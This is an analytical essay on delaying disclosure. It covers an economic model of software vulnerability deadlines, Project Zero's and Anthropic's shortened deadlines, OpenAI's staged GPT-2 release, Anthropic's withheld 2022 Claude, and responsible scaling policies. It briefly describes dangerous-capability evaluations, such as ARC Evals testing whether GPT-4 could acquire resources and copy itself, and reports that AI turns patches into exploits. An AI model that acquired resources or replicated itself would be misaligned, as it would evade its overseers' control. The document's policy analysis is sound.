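*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) gives the standard economic account of disclosure deadlines. In its model, a coordinator such as CERT/CC sets a deadline, and the software's maker then decides when to release a patch. Working faster costs the maker more, and the maker bears only part of the harm that the flaw does to users, so without a deadline it takes longer than would be best for everyone. A deadline can speed up the patch, but publishing the flaw before the maker can reasonably finish exposes users to attack.

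A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that:

- a secret flaw costs users 1 a day on average, because an attacker may find it independently;
- a published flaw without a patch costs them 16 a day;
- writing a patch in t days costs the maker 3,600/t, so a patch in 60 days costs 60 and one in 30 days costs 120;
- the maker bears a quarter of the users' losses, and a patch ends those losses at once.

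The coordinator has to predict how long the maker will take to patch the flaw. If the flaw stays secret until the patch is ready, a patch that takes t days costs the maker t/4 + 3,600/t, which is lowest at 120 days. The total cost to everyone is t + 3,600/t, which is lowest at 60 days. If the coordinator publishes at once, the maker loses 4 a day instead of 1/4, so it finishes the patch by day 30.

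With any deadline from 30 to 120 days, the maker finishes on the deadline. Before then, each extra day saves it more money than it loses through harm to users. After the deadline, the daily loss rises to 4, which is more than it saves by working slowly.

| Deadline | Day of patch | Harm to users | Cost of patch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: publish at once | 30 | 480 | 120 | 600 |
| 30 days | 30 | 30 | 120 | 150 |
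| 60 days | 60 | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| 90 days | 90 | 90 | 40 | 130 |
| None: keep secret until patched | 120 | 120 | 30 | 150 |

The best deadline lies between immediate publication and secrecy. The coordinator never publishes an unpatched flaw at this deadline, but the maker has to believe it would. In this example, setting the deadline a month too long adds only 10 to the total, so finders can use rather different periods without doing much damage. Immediate publication is by far the worst choice.

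### What the records show

Of the 2,131 flaws that Project Zero had reported with a 90-day deadline by July 2025, makers patched 95.5% in time. The rate was slightly higher after the team introduced its 14-day extension in February 2015. Of the 1,927 flaws since then, makers patched 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 during the extension. They missed the deadline for the other 60, or about 3%.

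Before February 2015 the team had published 35 of 204 flaws, or 17%, without a patch. Much of the drop from 17% to 3% came from the two-week extension, because the share that makers patched within 90 days rose only from about 83% to 85%. Some makers might have finished sooner without the option of an extension, but there is little evidence in these figures that 90 days became much easier to meet.

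Project Zero also credits deadlines with speeding up software makers. One responded 40% faster to flaws in the same product over a seven-year period, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. But the team that designed the policy chose both examples, and makers had other reasons to improve over those years. The contrast with the previous decade, when many patches took more than six months, is more persuasive but has the same weakness. Evidence for the wider benefits of disclosure is weaker. According to Landolt and colleagues, the security researcher Eric Rescorla found no clear statistical evidence that finding and disclosing flaws substantially improves software.

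By 3 November 2026, the log listed 57 of that year's reports as resolved, in a median time of 42 days. Makers resolved only 15 of them in the last three weeks before the deadline, so they do not simply let the work expand to fill the time, as the maker in the example does. But they would often have missed a shorter deadline, since they took more than 30 days to resolve 38 of the 57 reports and more than 60 days to resolve 21. The true figures are probably somewhat worse, because more than 40 other reports were still within their 90 days and the quickest repairs are listed first.

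Some small projects were quick. FreeType, an open-source project that makes software for displaying fonts, resolved four reports in four days or less, and the Linux kernel developers resolved five in 7 to 31 days. But a patch protects users only once it reaches their devices, and for 46 of the 57 reports Project Zero did not know when the first user had received the patch.

### Objections to the deadline

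Publishing a flaw that has no patch may harm the people the policy is meant to protect. Project Zero replies that these publications have made little difference to attackers. A successful attack usually requires several flaws, and the team normally publishes only one of them. Anyone skilled enough to find the others could probably have built a similar attack without the published one. Project Zero adds that a patch usually arrives soon after a missed deadline.

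This reply has become less convincing. Of the overdue flaws in Project Zero's November 2026 log, the two oldest had been reported on 17 March, so users of the affected software had gone without a patch for more than four months after the deadline. The team itself now argues that language models have made flaws much easier to exploit. If so, fewer attackers lack the necessary skill.

Critics can also object that a few powerful finders set the terms for everyone else. Google competes with many of the companies that receive its reports, and they cannot refuse the deadline. Google's Project Zero says only its own members and a few engineers who work with it normally see a report before publication. Project Zero also often helps write the patch.

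Project Zero's influence over software makers' priorities is harder to defend. A maker that rushes to meet its deadline may delay fixing a more dangerous flaw reported by someone else. The team argues that more researchers should set deadlines, so that makers would again rank flaws by importance. This might work for a large company with staff to spare, but a volunteer who maintains a small program would have more deadlines and no extra time to meet them.

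### The strain of 2026

Landolt and colleagues identify three conditions for the traditional waiting period to work. Attackers must not already know about the flaw. The maker must be able to patch it before someone else finds it. Once the patch is released, users must be able to install it before attackers can work out the flaw from it. By 2026 AI models had put all three in doubt.

On 13 November Project Zero dropped the extra 30 days. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explained that the allowance had lost its purpose because attackers could now learn the details of a flaw from its patch almost immediately. The team was also finding several flaws a week in products where it had once found a few a year, and it no longer had time to negotiate individual cases.

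Google Project Zero now publishes the details after 90 days whether or not a patch exists, without the old 14-day extension. The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. According to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026), the team phased in the change after consulting the makers to which it sends the most reports. The makers feared that an abrupt switch would expose unpatched flaws to attackers while they were still improving their procedures. Hardware flaws may still occasionally get more time.

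Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) went further, cutting the company's period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. The new terms apply to flaws the company reports from 1 January 2027, a year before Project Zero reaches 30 days. If a maker does not respond within 15 days, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* explains that Anthropic will still withhold the full technical details for 30 days after a patch. The two announcements came so close together, and gave such similar reasons, that it is hard to tell from their timing whether either organisation influenced the other.

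Project Zero's policy and the Arora model treat severity differently. Project Zero sets one deadline for all flaws because, it argues, severity affects the harm a flaw can do but not the chance that attackers will find it. But the difference in harm is itself a reason to vary the deadline. In the Arora model, the risk from a secret flaw is the chance of discovery multiplied by the damage, so a more harmful flaw deserves a shorter deadline even if it is no easier to find. A single deadline does prevent makers from gaining time by disputing a severity rating. Project Zero also says that it reports only flaws of substantial severity.

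### How strong is the evidence?

Anthropic says that independent finders are discovering the same flaws more often. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, gives this trend as the reason for the company's shorter deadlines. Outsiders cannot easily check the claim, since unpublished reports are private. It is plausible, because people who use similar models to examine the same program are likely to find some of the same flaws.

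Flaws are easier to count than cases where different people find the same one. VulnCheck's total for 2026 had reached 100,000 by November, more than double the total for 2025, according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. But a higher count does not by itself show that people are finding the same flaws more often. If programs contain a great many undiscovered flaws, two searches can easily turn up different ones.

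There is more direct evidence that attackers can exploit flaws faster. Landolt and colleagues cite research in which the time needed to turn a patch into a working attack fell from days or weeks to hours. In May 2026 the security researcher Himanshu Anand argued that the assumptions behind the 90 days no longer held, as The Decoder reported in *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. Silvanovich goes further and treats the delay as zero, though she calls this an imperfect model of attackers' behavior. Criminals seem interested too. In November Google's threat researchers reported finding an exposed server with an attacker's system for researching flaws and turning them into weapons.

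If rediscovery is becoming more common, the Arora model supports a shorter deadline. If a secret flaw in the earlier example costs users 4 a day instead of 1, the best deadline falls from 60 days to 30. A 90-day deadline no longer has any effect, because the maker would finish by day 60 anyway. A later model also gives some support to earlier disclosure. In *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, disclosure can be the best policy only when attackers can search for new flaws cheaply, and AI is making that search cheaper.

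The same deadline can do harm if the maker cannot meet it. Suppose a small project has to spend four times as much to write a patch in any given time. With a 30-day deadline, it still finishes on day 60, so its users are exposed to a published flaw for a month. The total cost is 840, compared with 480 for a 60-day deadline. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that software maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up", and some of the makers that Project Zero consulted also feared that others would stop trying.

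Anthropic promises to send practical guidance with each report, and a patch or temporary protection where possible. It also excludes flaws that its AI has found but no human has reviewed, which should spare maintainers some false alarms. It will agree a timetable with makers whose software is hard to update, such as programs that run critical infrastructure. This help could matter more to a small project than another month, since a good patch from the finder removes much of the work. The help does less for organisations that install patches only once a month. Ivan Milenkovic of the security company Qualys told Infosecurity Magazine that these organisations were now slower than disclosure, but he thought the alternative was letting attackers set the deadline.

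Landolt and colleagues conclude that the more useful delay now comes earlier, when an AI developer decides who gets a new model first, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing.

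## GPT-2: a staged release meant as an example

Seven years before Project Glasswing, OpenAI tried to control when other people got a powerful AI model. On 14 February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage of text. Given two sentences about unicorns in the Andes, for example, it produced a nine-paragraph news story. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse, so it published a much smaller version and withheld the full one.

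OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described GPT-2's staged release as "an experiment in responsible disclosure". OpenAI said it was not sure the decision was right, but it believed that AI researchers would eventually have to deal with publication norms, and it hoped the experiment would "serve as a case study". First movers rarely say openly, at the time, that they are delaying partly to influence others. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who co-wrote the announcement, later moved to Anthropic.

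OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, and wanted to limit how many did so at first and give people more time to discuss the consequences. But it set no condition for releasing the rest, and promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It didn't offer terms that others could copy until May, when it adopted a staged release and began sharing the larger versions privately with selected partners.

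| Month in 2019 | Largest version available to everyone | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions, including the unreleased ones |
| August | 774 million | A report on the release and a model legal agreement for sharing unreleased systems |
| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's output and a summary of the model's risks |

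Parameters are the numbers adjusted during training, and a model with more of them can usually write more coherently. OpenAI at first gave slightly lower parameter counts for the three smaller versions. ADTmag's *OpenAI Language Model Update* (2019) dates the last release to 5 November, almost nine months after the announcement.

### What OpenAI did with the time

By August, four universities and institutes were studying the 774-million-parameter version and the unreleased full model. Cornell University looked at whether readers believed the text. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon tested it for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how easily people could detect output from models given further training on specialised text.

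In the Cornell research, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had selected some of the outputs, much as a propagandist would. The published study, *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020), describes in its method appendix a first round on 24 July 2019 with 125 people for each version of a story about North Korea.

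Cornell also compared the model sizes on a ten-point credibility scale. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said that the small final increase made it more inclined to release the full model. This reasoning was sensible but incomplete, because most of the increase had come with the 774-million version, which OpenAI had already released. A developer that compares each version only with the last one it published can gradually end up releasing a model that it would have refused to release in one step.

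The Middlebury researchers trained GPT-2 further on texts from four ideologies (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism) and got it to produce propaganda for each. This showed that extremists could misuse the model, but not that any had. OpenAI monitored for misuse and found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. It acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. The public had only the smaller versions for most of the nine months, so the lack of known misuse was weaker evidence about the largest version.

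Machine-written text remained hard to detect reliably. In August OpenAI estimated that a useful detector would probably have to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time, while existing methods were right only in the low to mid 90s. In November its own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output. If 100 articles out of 10,000 are machine-written, a detector that is right about 95% of the time on each kind will catch 95 of them but also flag 495 genuine articles, so about five out of six flagged articles will be genuine. With 99.9% accuracy, it would catch nearly all the machine-written articles and flag only about ten genuine ones.

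OpenAI said in August that a partner's findings, or misuse of the version it had just released, could change its plan to publish the full model. It did not say how much misuse, or how high a credibility score, would lead it to do so. Other developers could therefore copy the schedule and the kinds of study, but they had no threshold for deciding when to change a release plan.

By November other groups had released larger language models. OpenAI still completed its original plan, to give other developers a test case of a full staged release. The last part of the delay could hardly have kept large language models from anyone who wanted one, so it was mainly useful as a demonstration.

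### Who followed

The first lesson in OpenAI's six-month review in August was "Coordination is difficult, but possible." Nobody had yet publicly released a full-size model, although OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. If six groups each had a 10% chance of publishing, all six would hold back only about 53% of the time. But OpenAI did not name the groups, and some may have had commercial reasons to keep their models private. OpenAI said coordination was difficult because the conversations required candour about proprietary systems and it was often unclear whom to approach.

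The evidence is better for four followers whose decisions were public. Hugging Face, a company that makes tools for language models, released a demonstration chatbot based on GPT-2 but withheld the large version. As Crootof describes, it also explained how people could misuse the system and suggested ways to recognise misleading chatbots.

Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover, a similar model, to generate fake news and study how to detect it. They held back the large version, which Crootof attributes partly to OpenAI's argument. But other researchers could get the larger versions by emailing the team, which published them several months later, according to Shevlane and Dafoe. The team also accepted much of the case against withholding models, arguing that malicious actors could easily build their own and that defenders needed to know what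 they faced.

The Israeli company AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, on the grounds that this was "equivalent in size to the publicly released versions of Grover and GPT-2". The figure worked as a focal point, but AI21 copied the current limit without the studies that were supposed to justify raising it. A company that only matched OpenAI's limit could release a larger model as soon as OpenAI did.

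Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, replicated GPT-2 with about a week of computing on Google's specialised chips and announced on Twitter that he would release the result. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes this as deliberate defiance of OpenAI's strategy. After talking to OpenAI and other researchers, Leahy decided to keep the model private.

Leahy's model was much weaker than OpenAI's. *Addendum: Evaluation of My Model* gives its scores on three standard tests of predicting text, on which lower is better. It scored 43.79 on one where GPT-2 scored 18.67, and 109.47 on another where GPT-2 scored 8.63. Leahy doubted that it was even as dangerous as OpenAI's smallest version, though someone might have used it as a shortcut to a better one. He withheld a model he considered nearly harmless because he thought releasing it would undermine his message to others. He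 gave up recognition more than he prevented harm, which makes his decision unusually good evidence of a norm.

Crootof treats most of these cases as evidence that OpenAI was already succeeding as a norm entrepreneur. Her list largely matches the one in OpenAI's August review, and she thanks Clark and his colleague Miles Brundage for conversations that informed her article. The individual cases are still fairly convincing, especially those of AI21 and Leahy, but neither list is an independent survey of what the whole field did.

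### Who published anyway

The restraint that OpenAI reported in August soon ended. While OpenAI was still withholding the full model, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, made and published their own copy. Their paper with colleagues, *OpenGPT-2*, puts the cost of training at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided through a research programme. On most tests, their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's.

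The Brown team argued that OpenAI's delay could work only if the model was hard to copy. Two students with no experience in language modelling had copied it, so many other interested parties could too. The team also believed that large language models were the best way to detect machine-written text, and that defenders therefore needed them. It had a point about detection, since OpenAI found that training a detector on a larger model's output made it more accurate. But OpenAI had already published such output in May, which gave defenders useful material without giving anyone the full model.

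The Brown students had adapted most of their code from Grover. Grover's team had followed GPT-2's example only in part, withholding the large model but publishing the code for building it, which made the delay easier to defeat. The students also tried several times to contact GPT-2's developers about technical details and got no answer. Conversation had helped to change Leahy's mind, but there is no way to know whether it would have changed the students' minds.

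Salesforce, a business software company, also published a language model without delay. Its chief scientist, Richard Socher, had first criticised OpenAI's delay because he thought such models were not dangerous. When he later defended his own team's release, he accepted that they were dangerous but argued that this was a reason for openness. He wrote that researchers needed access to the tools, as in information security, to expose and guard against malicious uses. He opposed delay both before and after he changed his mind about the danger, so more evidence of danger would probably not have made him wait.

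OpenAI faced more capable rivals than the physicists of 1939 did. By August 2019, the chipmaker NVIDIA had trained a version of GPT-2 with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as the original. OpenAI also faced smaller rivals, such as Leahy and the Brown students, who had no product to protect and could gain a reputation by publishing.

### Objections to the delay

Many critics thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. Crootof reports that some accused it of fear-mongering to attract attention and others suggested it rename itself "ClosedAI". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, complained that OpenAI had let a few journalists use the full model before it published the research. This led to headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse." Researchers who might have corrected such headlines could not test the model and had only a bullet-point list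 of risks to examine.

Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, argued for releasing the model in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, an essay in The Gradient. He pointed out that the unicorns in OpenAI's showcase story had one horn in one sentence and four in the next, and argued that nobody could directly misuse any of the samples. He later corrected part of his criticism because he had linked to the wrong set of unselected samples. The right ones were much closer in quality to those OpenAI had chosen to show.

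Zhang also argued that secrecy is the wrong defence against technology that deceives people. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people knew that photographs could be altered. Photoshop has done less damage because everyone knows about it. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* replied that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. It added that publicity about GPT-2 could warn people about machine-written text without giving them the model. Zhang answered that few people read research blogs, while tools built on open models reached far more people.

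A second complaint was that the delay harmed independent research. Google had published its language model BERT in full less than six months earlier, and other researchers had quickly built on it. EFF said that OpenAI was preventing outsiders from studying the risks it warned about, and asked it to give at least academics full access. OpenAI's partnerships from May onwards partly met this request. Crootof credits them with reducing the advantage that closed publication gives large institutions over small ones. But OpenAI chose the partners, and other researchers had to wait for the full model or find the money to train one.

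Critics also disliked the length of the delay and the lack of an end date. Gokaslan told Shevlane and Dafoe that researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a software flaw. Zhang would accept a short delay but urged OpenAI to set a specific release date. A fixed date would have been easier for others to copy and harder for OpenAI to extend quietly, but it would also have committed OpenAI to releasing the model even if its partners found something alarming. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), an essay published the day after the announcement, set out the case for release because hardly anyone had yet done so carefully. Its author was not ready to say whether OpenAI had been wrong.

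### Was safety a pretext?

OpenAI is unlikely to have delayed GPT-2 to keep a commercial advantage, because it gave away the full model and code nine months later. The release does not rule out the charge that OpenAI wanted publicity, since it had already received most of the attention in February.

EFF was more worried about the companies that might follow. Private laboratories already had commercial reasons to withhold code and data, and the expectation of openness was one of the few pressures on them to publish. If a respected laboratory withheld work in the name of safety, others might decide this was acceptable whatever their real reasons, and copy the secrecy without the partner studies or the eventual release. OpenAI could do little to prevent this.

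Crootof thinks public criticism can keep such claims in check. When a developer's reasons do not pass "the laugh test", others can say so, and their criticism helps define the norm. This happened with GPT-2, where critics could test the smaller versions and the replications.

### Why software flaws were a poor model

EFF also objected to the phrase "responsible disclosure", because nobody could patch society's vulnerability to convincing fake text the way a software maker patches a program. It concluded that waiting would not reduce the risk, which would grow as powerful institutions reproduced the work while the public remained unaware of it.

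Shevlane and Dafoe agreed that the comparison was poor but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. In their framework, publication helps attackers most when they are skilled enough to use a discovery but not to make it themselves. It helps defenders when they did not already know about the problem, can find a solution and can get people to adopt it, as is often the case with software flaws.

In 2003 a researcher explained how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. He said no simple measure short of replacing the master-key system would fully prevent this. Owners learned of the danger from his publication, but it gave them no cheap way to remove it.

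Machine-written text is more like the locks than the software. A detector that catches 95% of GPT-2's output doesn't remove the problem as a patch would, and readers can't become sceptical overnight. This weakens the arguments of Socher and the Brown team, who assumed that openness would help defenders as much as it does in computer security. It also weakens Gokaslan's comparison with a one-month delay, because a month suits software only if the maker can write a patch in that time. But the lack of a patch does not show that waiting nine months was any better. The benefit of a longer delay depended on how people used the time, and they produced some useful studies but no reliable defence.

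Shevlane and Dafoe also think researchers should disregard the likelihood that someone else will soon publish anyway, and ask what they would want the whole field to do. Otherwise every group could excuse its release by pointing to the others, as the Brown team did when it said its efforts were "not unique". This advice suits a first mover trying to set a norm, but a group deciding alone could give up the benefits of publishing and protect almost nobody if a rival is certain to publish next week. Shevlane and Dafoe also considered only deliberate misuse and left out the scientific and economic benefits of openness, so their framework cannot by itself determine whether a developer should publish.

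### What lasted

CSET noted that AI researchers did not agree on firm publication norms in 2019. The discussion continued at the Partnership on AI, an association of companies, universities and campaign groups. It held a dinner with OpenAI on the subject soon after the announcement, began a joint project that summer and later published recommendations. These were voluntary, and the GPT-2 release did not lead directly to any law.

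OpenAI soon changed its approach. In June 2020 it introduced GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2, and kept the model on its own computers. Approved users sent it text through an online interface and received the output. This let OpenAI watch for misuse and cut off offenders. OpenAI could also charge for access, which made it harder to dismiss the objection that safety was a pretext. Unlike the staged release, which had led to full publication, this arrangement could continue indefinitely. OpenAI did not publish the parameters of another large language model until August 2025.

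The practice of publishing information about risks lasted better. With the full GPT-2, OpenAI released a model card, a short document describing the model's biases and limits. OpenAI based the format on an earlier proposal by other researchers, so it cannot take all the credit for the practice. Leading developers now commonly publish much longer documents with their main models, including models with restricted access, such as Claude Mythos Preview.

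The restraint on publishing parameters mostly disappeared. Leahy had made the clearest sacrifice of any follower for OpenAI's norm, but he went on to co-found EleutherAI, a group that trains large language models and gives them away. EleutherAI rejected the norm. Its *Why Release a Large Language Model* cites his writing in support of the view that limiting access to such models is "a misguided attempt at security".

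Training also became far cheaper. The Brown students' estimate in 2019 was $50,000, but Willison (2024) noted in *GPT-2 five years later* that by June 2024 anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20. Willison was commenting on an essay in which Clark looked back at the decision and compared forecasting AI risks to trading shares, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when. Much larger open-weight models were freely available by mid-2024, and companies were still publishing new ones in 2026.

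## Anthropic's unreleased Claude of 2022 and the promises to pause

In the spring of 2022 Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, and kept it for internal research. It released Claude in March 2023, more than three months after OpenAI's ChatGPT had made chatbots famous. OpenAI had presented GPT-2's delay as an example to others from the first day, but Anthropic explained its delay only as it was ending. In September 2023 Anthropic publicly promised in advance to hold back future models if they became dangerous before it had suitable safeguards. Rivals and lawmakers copied much of that policy, but Anthropic withdrew its central promise in February 2026.

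### A delay that few people saw

Anthropic briefly gave its reasons in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), an essay published the month Claude was released. It had chosen to use the model for safety research, and began deploying it once the gap between Claude and the best publicly available systems had narrowed. It also did not want to speed up AI progress, so it generally kept research on more capable models private and was careful even about demonstrating what they could do.

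Amodei gave a more dramatic account on a podcast in February 2026. According to NDTV, he said the company had worried that releasing Claude would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. The two explanations are compatible, but he gave the second almost four years after the decision, when he had a reputation for caution to defend.

By Anthropic's own description, it was waiting for others to catch up, which left the least patient rival to choose the date.

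CSET made the best-known argument for the delay in *Decoding Intentions* (October 2023), a paper for policymakers on how to tell whether companies and governments mean what they say. It treats the delay as an *installment cost*, a cost that the sender of a signal bears later and cannot recover. By giving up future revenue, Anthropic made its safety claims more credible and, in CSET's view, helped promote norms for the industry. The paper contrasted the delay with the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to cause. Co-author Helen Toner sat on OpenAI's board at the time, and Altman reportedly objected to the comparison.

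The delay probably did hurt Anthropic commercially. Amodei called it "very commercially expensive" and thought it had probably lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI. But a loss is evidence of sincerity only if the company expected it, and in 2022 nobody knew how popular chatbots would become. If Anthropic believed that releasing Claude would start an arms race, it must have expected the product to attract attention. This reasoning supports CSET's argument, although it relies on Amodei's later account.

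Rivals learned almost nothing from the delay while it lasted, and a rumour about Claude made OpenAI hurry. According to a Reuters story that Inside Retail republished in June 2026, OpenAI officials had considered launching a chat assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November 2022 they heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Altman told staff to produce one as quickly as possible, and ChatGPT came out two weeks later. Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race* gave a similar account in February 2023, before Anthropic published its explanation. It reported that some OpenAI executives feared rivals would upstage them and hoped that releasing an older model would bring in useful feedback. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources.

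OpenAI had apparently heard that Anthropic had a chatbot, but not that Anthropic intended to hold it back. This was worse than an invisible delay in the two-developer game, which merely fails to influence the rival. Anthropic could have announced the delay, but that would also have revealed that the chatbot worked, and might have started the race anyway.

Amodei estimated that the world "gained a few months". If Claude would otherwise have been released in June 2022, the delay put off the start of the race by about five months, until ChatGPT's release. But if OpenAI had heard no rumour and kept to its March 2023 date, the race would have started more than three months later still. The delay may have gained some time, but no rival is known to have postponed a chatbot because of it.

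CSET's argument is stronger if the audience is governments, because they can learn something about a company from a sacrifice even if they only hear of it later. They still have to rely on the company's account of when the model was ready and why the company waited.

### OpenAI's tests of GPT-4

OpenAI was also holding back a model during these months. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022 and came out in March 2023 with a system card that described how OpenAI had tested it. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes some of these tests. OpenAI gave early access to ARC Evals, a group that examined whether models could acquire resources and copy themselves. ARC Evals concluded that the version it tested lacked the dangerous capabilities it was looking for. Other testers checked whether GPT-4 could find and exploit software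 flaws or provide information for making nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

Other developers could copy these tests regardless of what they thought of OpenAI's motives. ARC Evals also tested Claude, but Claude and GPT-4 came out in the same month, so the timing does not show that either company followed the other. Alaga and Schuett cite a survey conducted soon afterwards, in which 98% of 51 experts agreed that leading laboratories should test for dangerous capabilities, and 93% thought they should pause development if they found sufficiently dangerous ones.

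CSET thought the system card had been less successful as a signal, because the sudden launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. Outsiders could reasonably wonder whether OpenAI's patience with GPT-4 or its haste with ChatGPT was typical. The system card also described tests that OpenAI had already finished, and did not give rivals a rule, fixed in advance, for which results should stop a release.

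### Promising to wait

A *conditional commitment* provides such a rule. The company names a dangerous capability, such as helping someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, and then tests its models for that capability. If a model has it, the company must wait until certain safeguards are in place, such as filters that block dangerous requests and protection against theft of the model.

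Anthropic said in March 2023 that it planned to make commitments of this kind, and it published its first Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September. The policy matched capability levels with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

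A company that promises to pause gives up nothing until a model meets the condition for pausing. Suppose the company sees a 10% chance that a model will become dangerous before its safeguards are ready, and that it would then lose 50 units of value by pausing. When it signs, its expected loss is only 5. If the condition is met, the loss from pausing becomes 50, and a company that cares only about its own interests will pause only if it would lose more by breaking the promise. CSET calls this kind of signal *tying hands*, because the sender faces a penalty if it backs down. The signature alone is weak evidence, because a company that intends to break its word can sign as easily as one that intends to keep it.

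A promise to pause gives a company a reason to build safeguards before it has to keep the promise, just as the containment levels agreed at Asilomar gave biologists a reason to breed safer bacteria. Anthropic regards this pressure to prepare as one of its policy's successes.

But a company that writes its own conditions can change them. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic revised the security standard for its third safety level so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, a change it called minor. About a week later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied the standard to. It was also difficult to test whether a model had reached a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like.

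### Who copied the policy

Anthropic wanted others to copy its approach. It said its policy should be "exportable", and a year later it said it aimed to offer an example that other companies might draw on. When the policy appeared, Alaga and Schuett found few similar efforts besides ARC Evals' plans to research such policies.

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The original version allowed the company to release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and to continue developing one only if that risk was "high" or lower. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework, which defined critical capability levels and called for tests that would give early warning of them. Google DeepMind promised a plan for responding to a warning, but was less definite about stopping.

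A few days later, 16 companies from several continents signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a safety framework and to set its own threshold at which severe risks would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that threshold.

The companies' policies all link capability thresholds to safeguards, which suggests that the companies were influencing one another. But ARC Evals had been working on the same idea, and the British government had asked leading developers for their safety policies before a summit in November 2023. Anthropic probably made such policies spread faster and partly shaped them, but similar ones might well have appeared without it.

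### What became law

GovAI says frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for frontier AI regulation in California, New York and the European Union. Lawmakers were more willing to require developers to have a safety framework than to require them to wait.

| Rule | Main duties of the largest developers | Does it require delay? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents | Only if the developer's own framework does |
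| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report safety incidents within 72 hours | Only if the developer's own framework does |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 | Assess severe risks against criteria chosen in advance, and reduce them where necessary | Yes, if the developer finds the risks unacceptable |

Lawmakers in California and New York had tried to go further. California's SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. Qi points out that its replacement, SB 53, requires disclosures but does not require developers to test the quality of their systems. New York's legislature passed a similar prohibition in 2025, but the final version of the RAISE Act left it out.

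SB 53 can still turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty, because a large developer that breaks its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation. This gives developers a reason to promise less, since a vague framework is harder to break than a strict one. They can also rewrite their frameworks, as long as they publish material changes with an explanation.

The EU code comes closest to the original idea. Its signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its severe risks acceptable. Otherwise, they agree to reduce the risks first, or to restrict or withhold the model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act also imposes duties on companies that do not sign, including adversarial testing of the most powerful models. The main weakness of the code's requirement to wait is that each company sets its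 own criteria and decides whether its model has met them.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the company's promise to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind its models. Semafor's headline was *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In a statement to Business Insider that Firstpost reported, Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

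The policy treats pausing as a collective action problem. If a careful developer stopped while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on advanced models. Qi quotes Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals continued.

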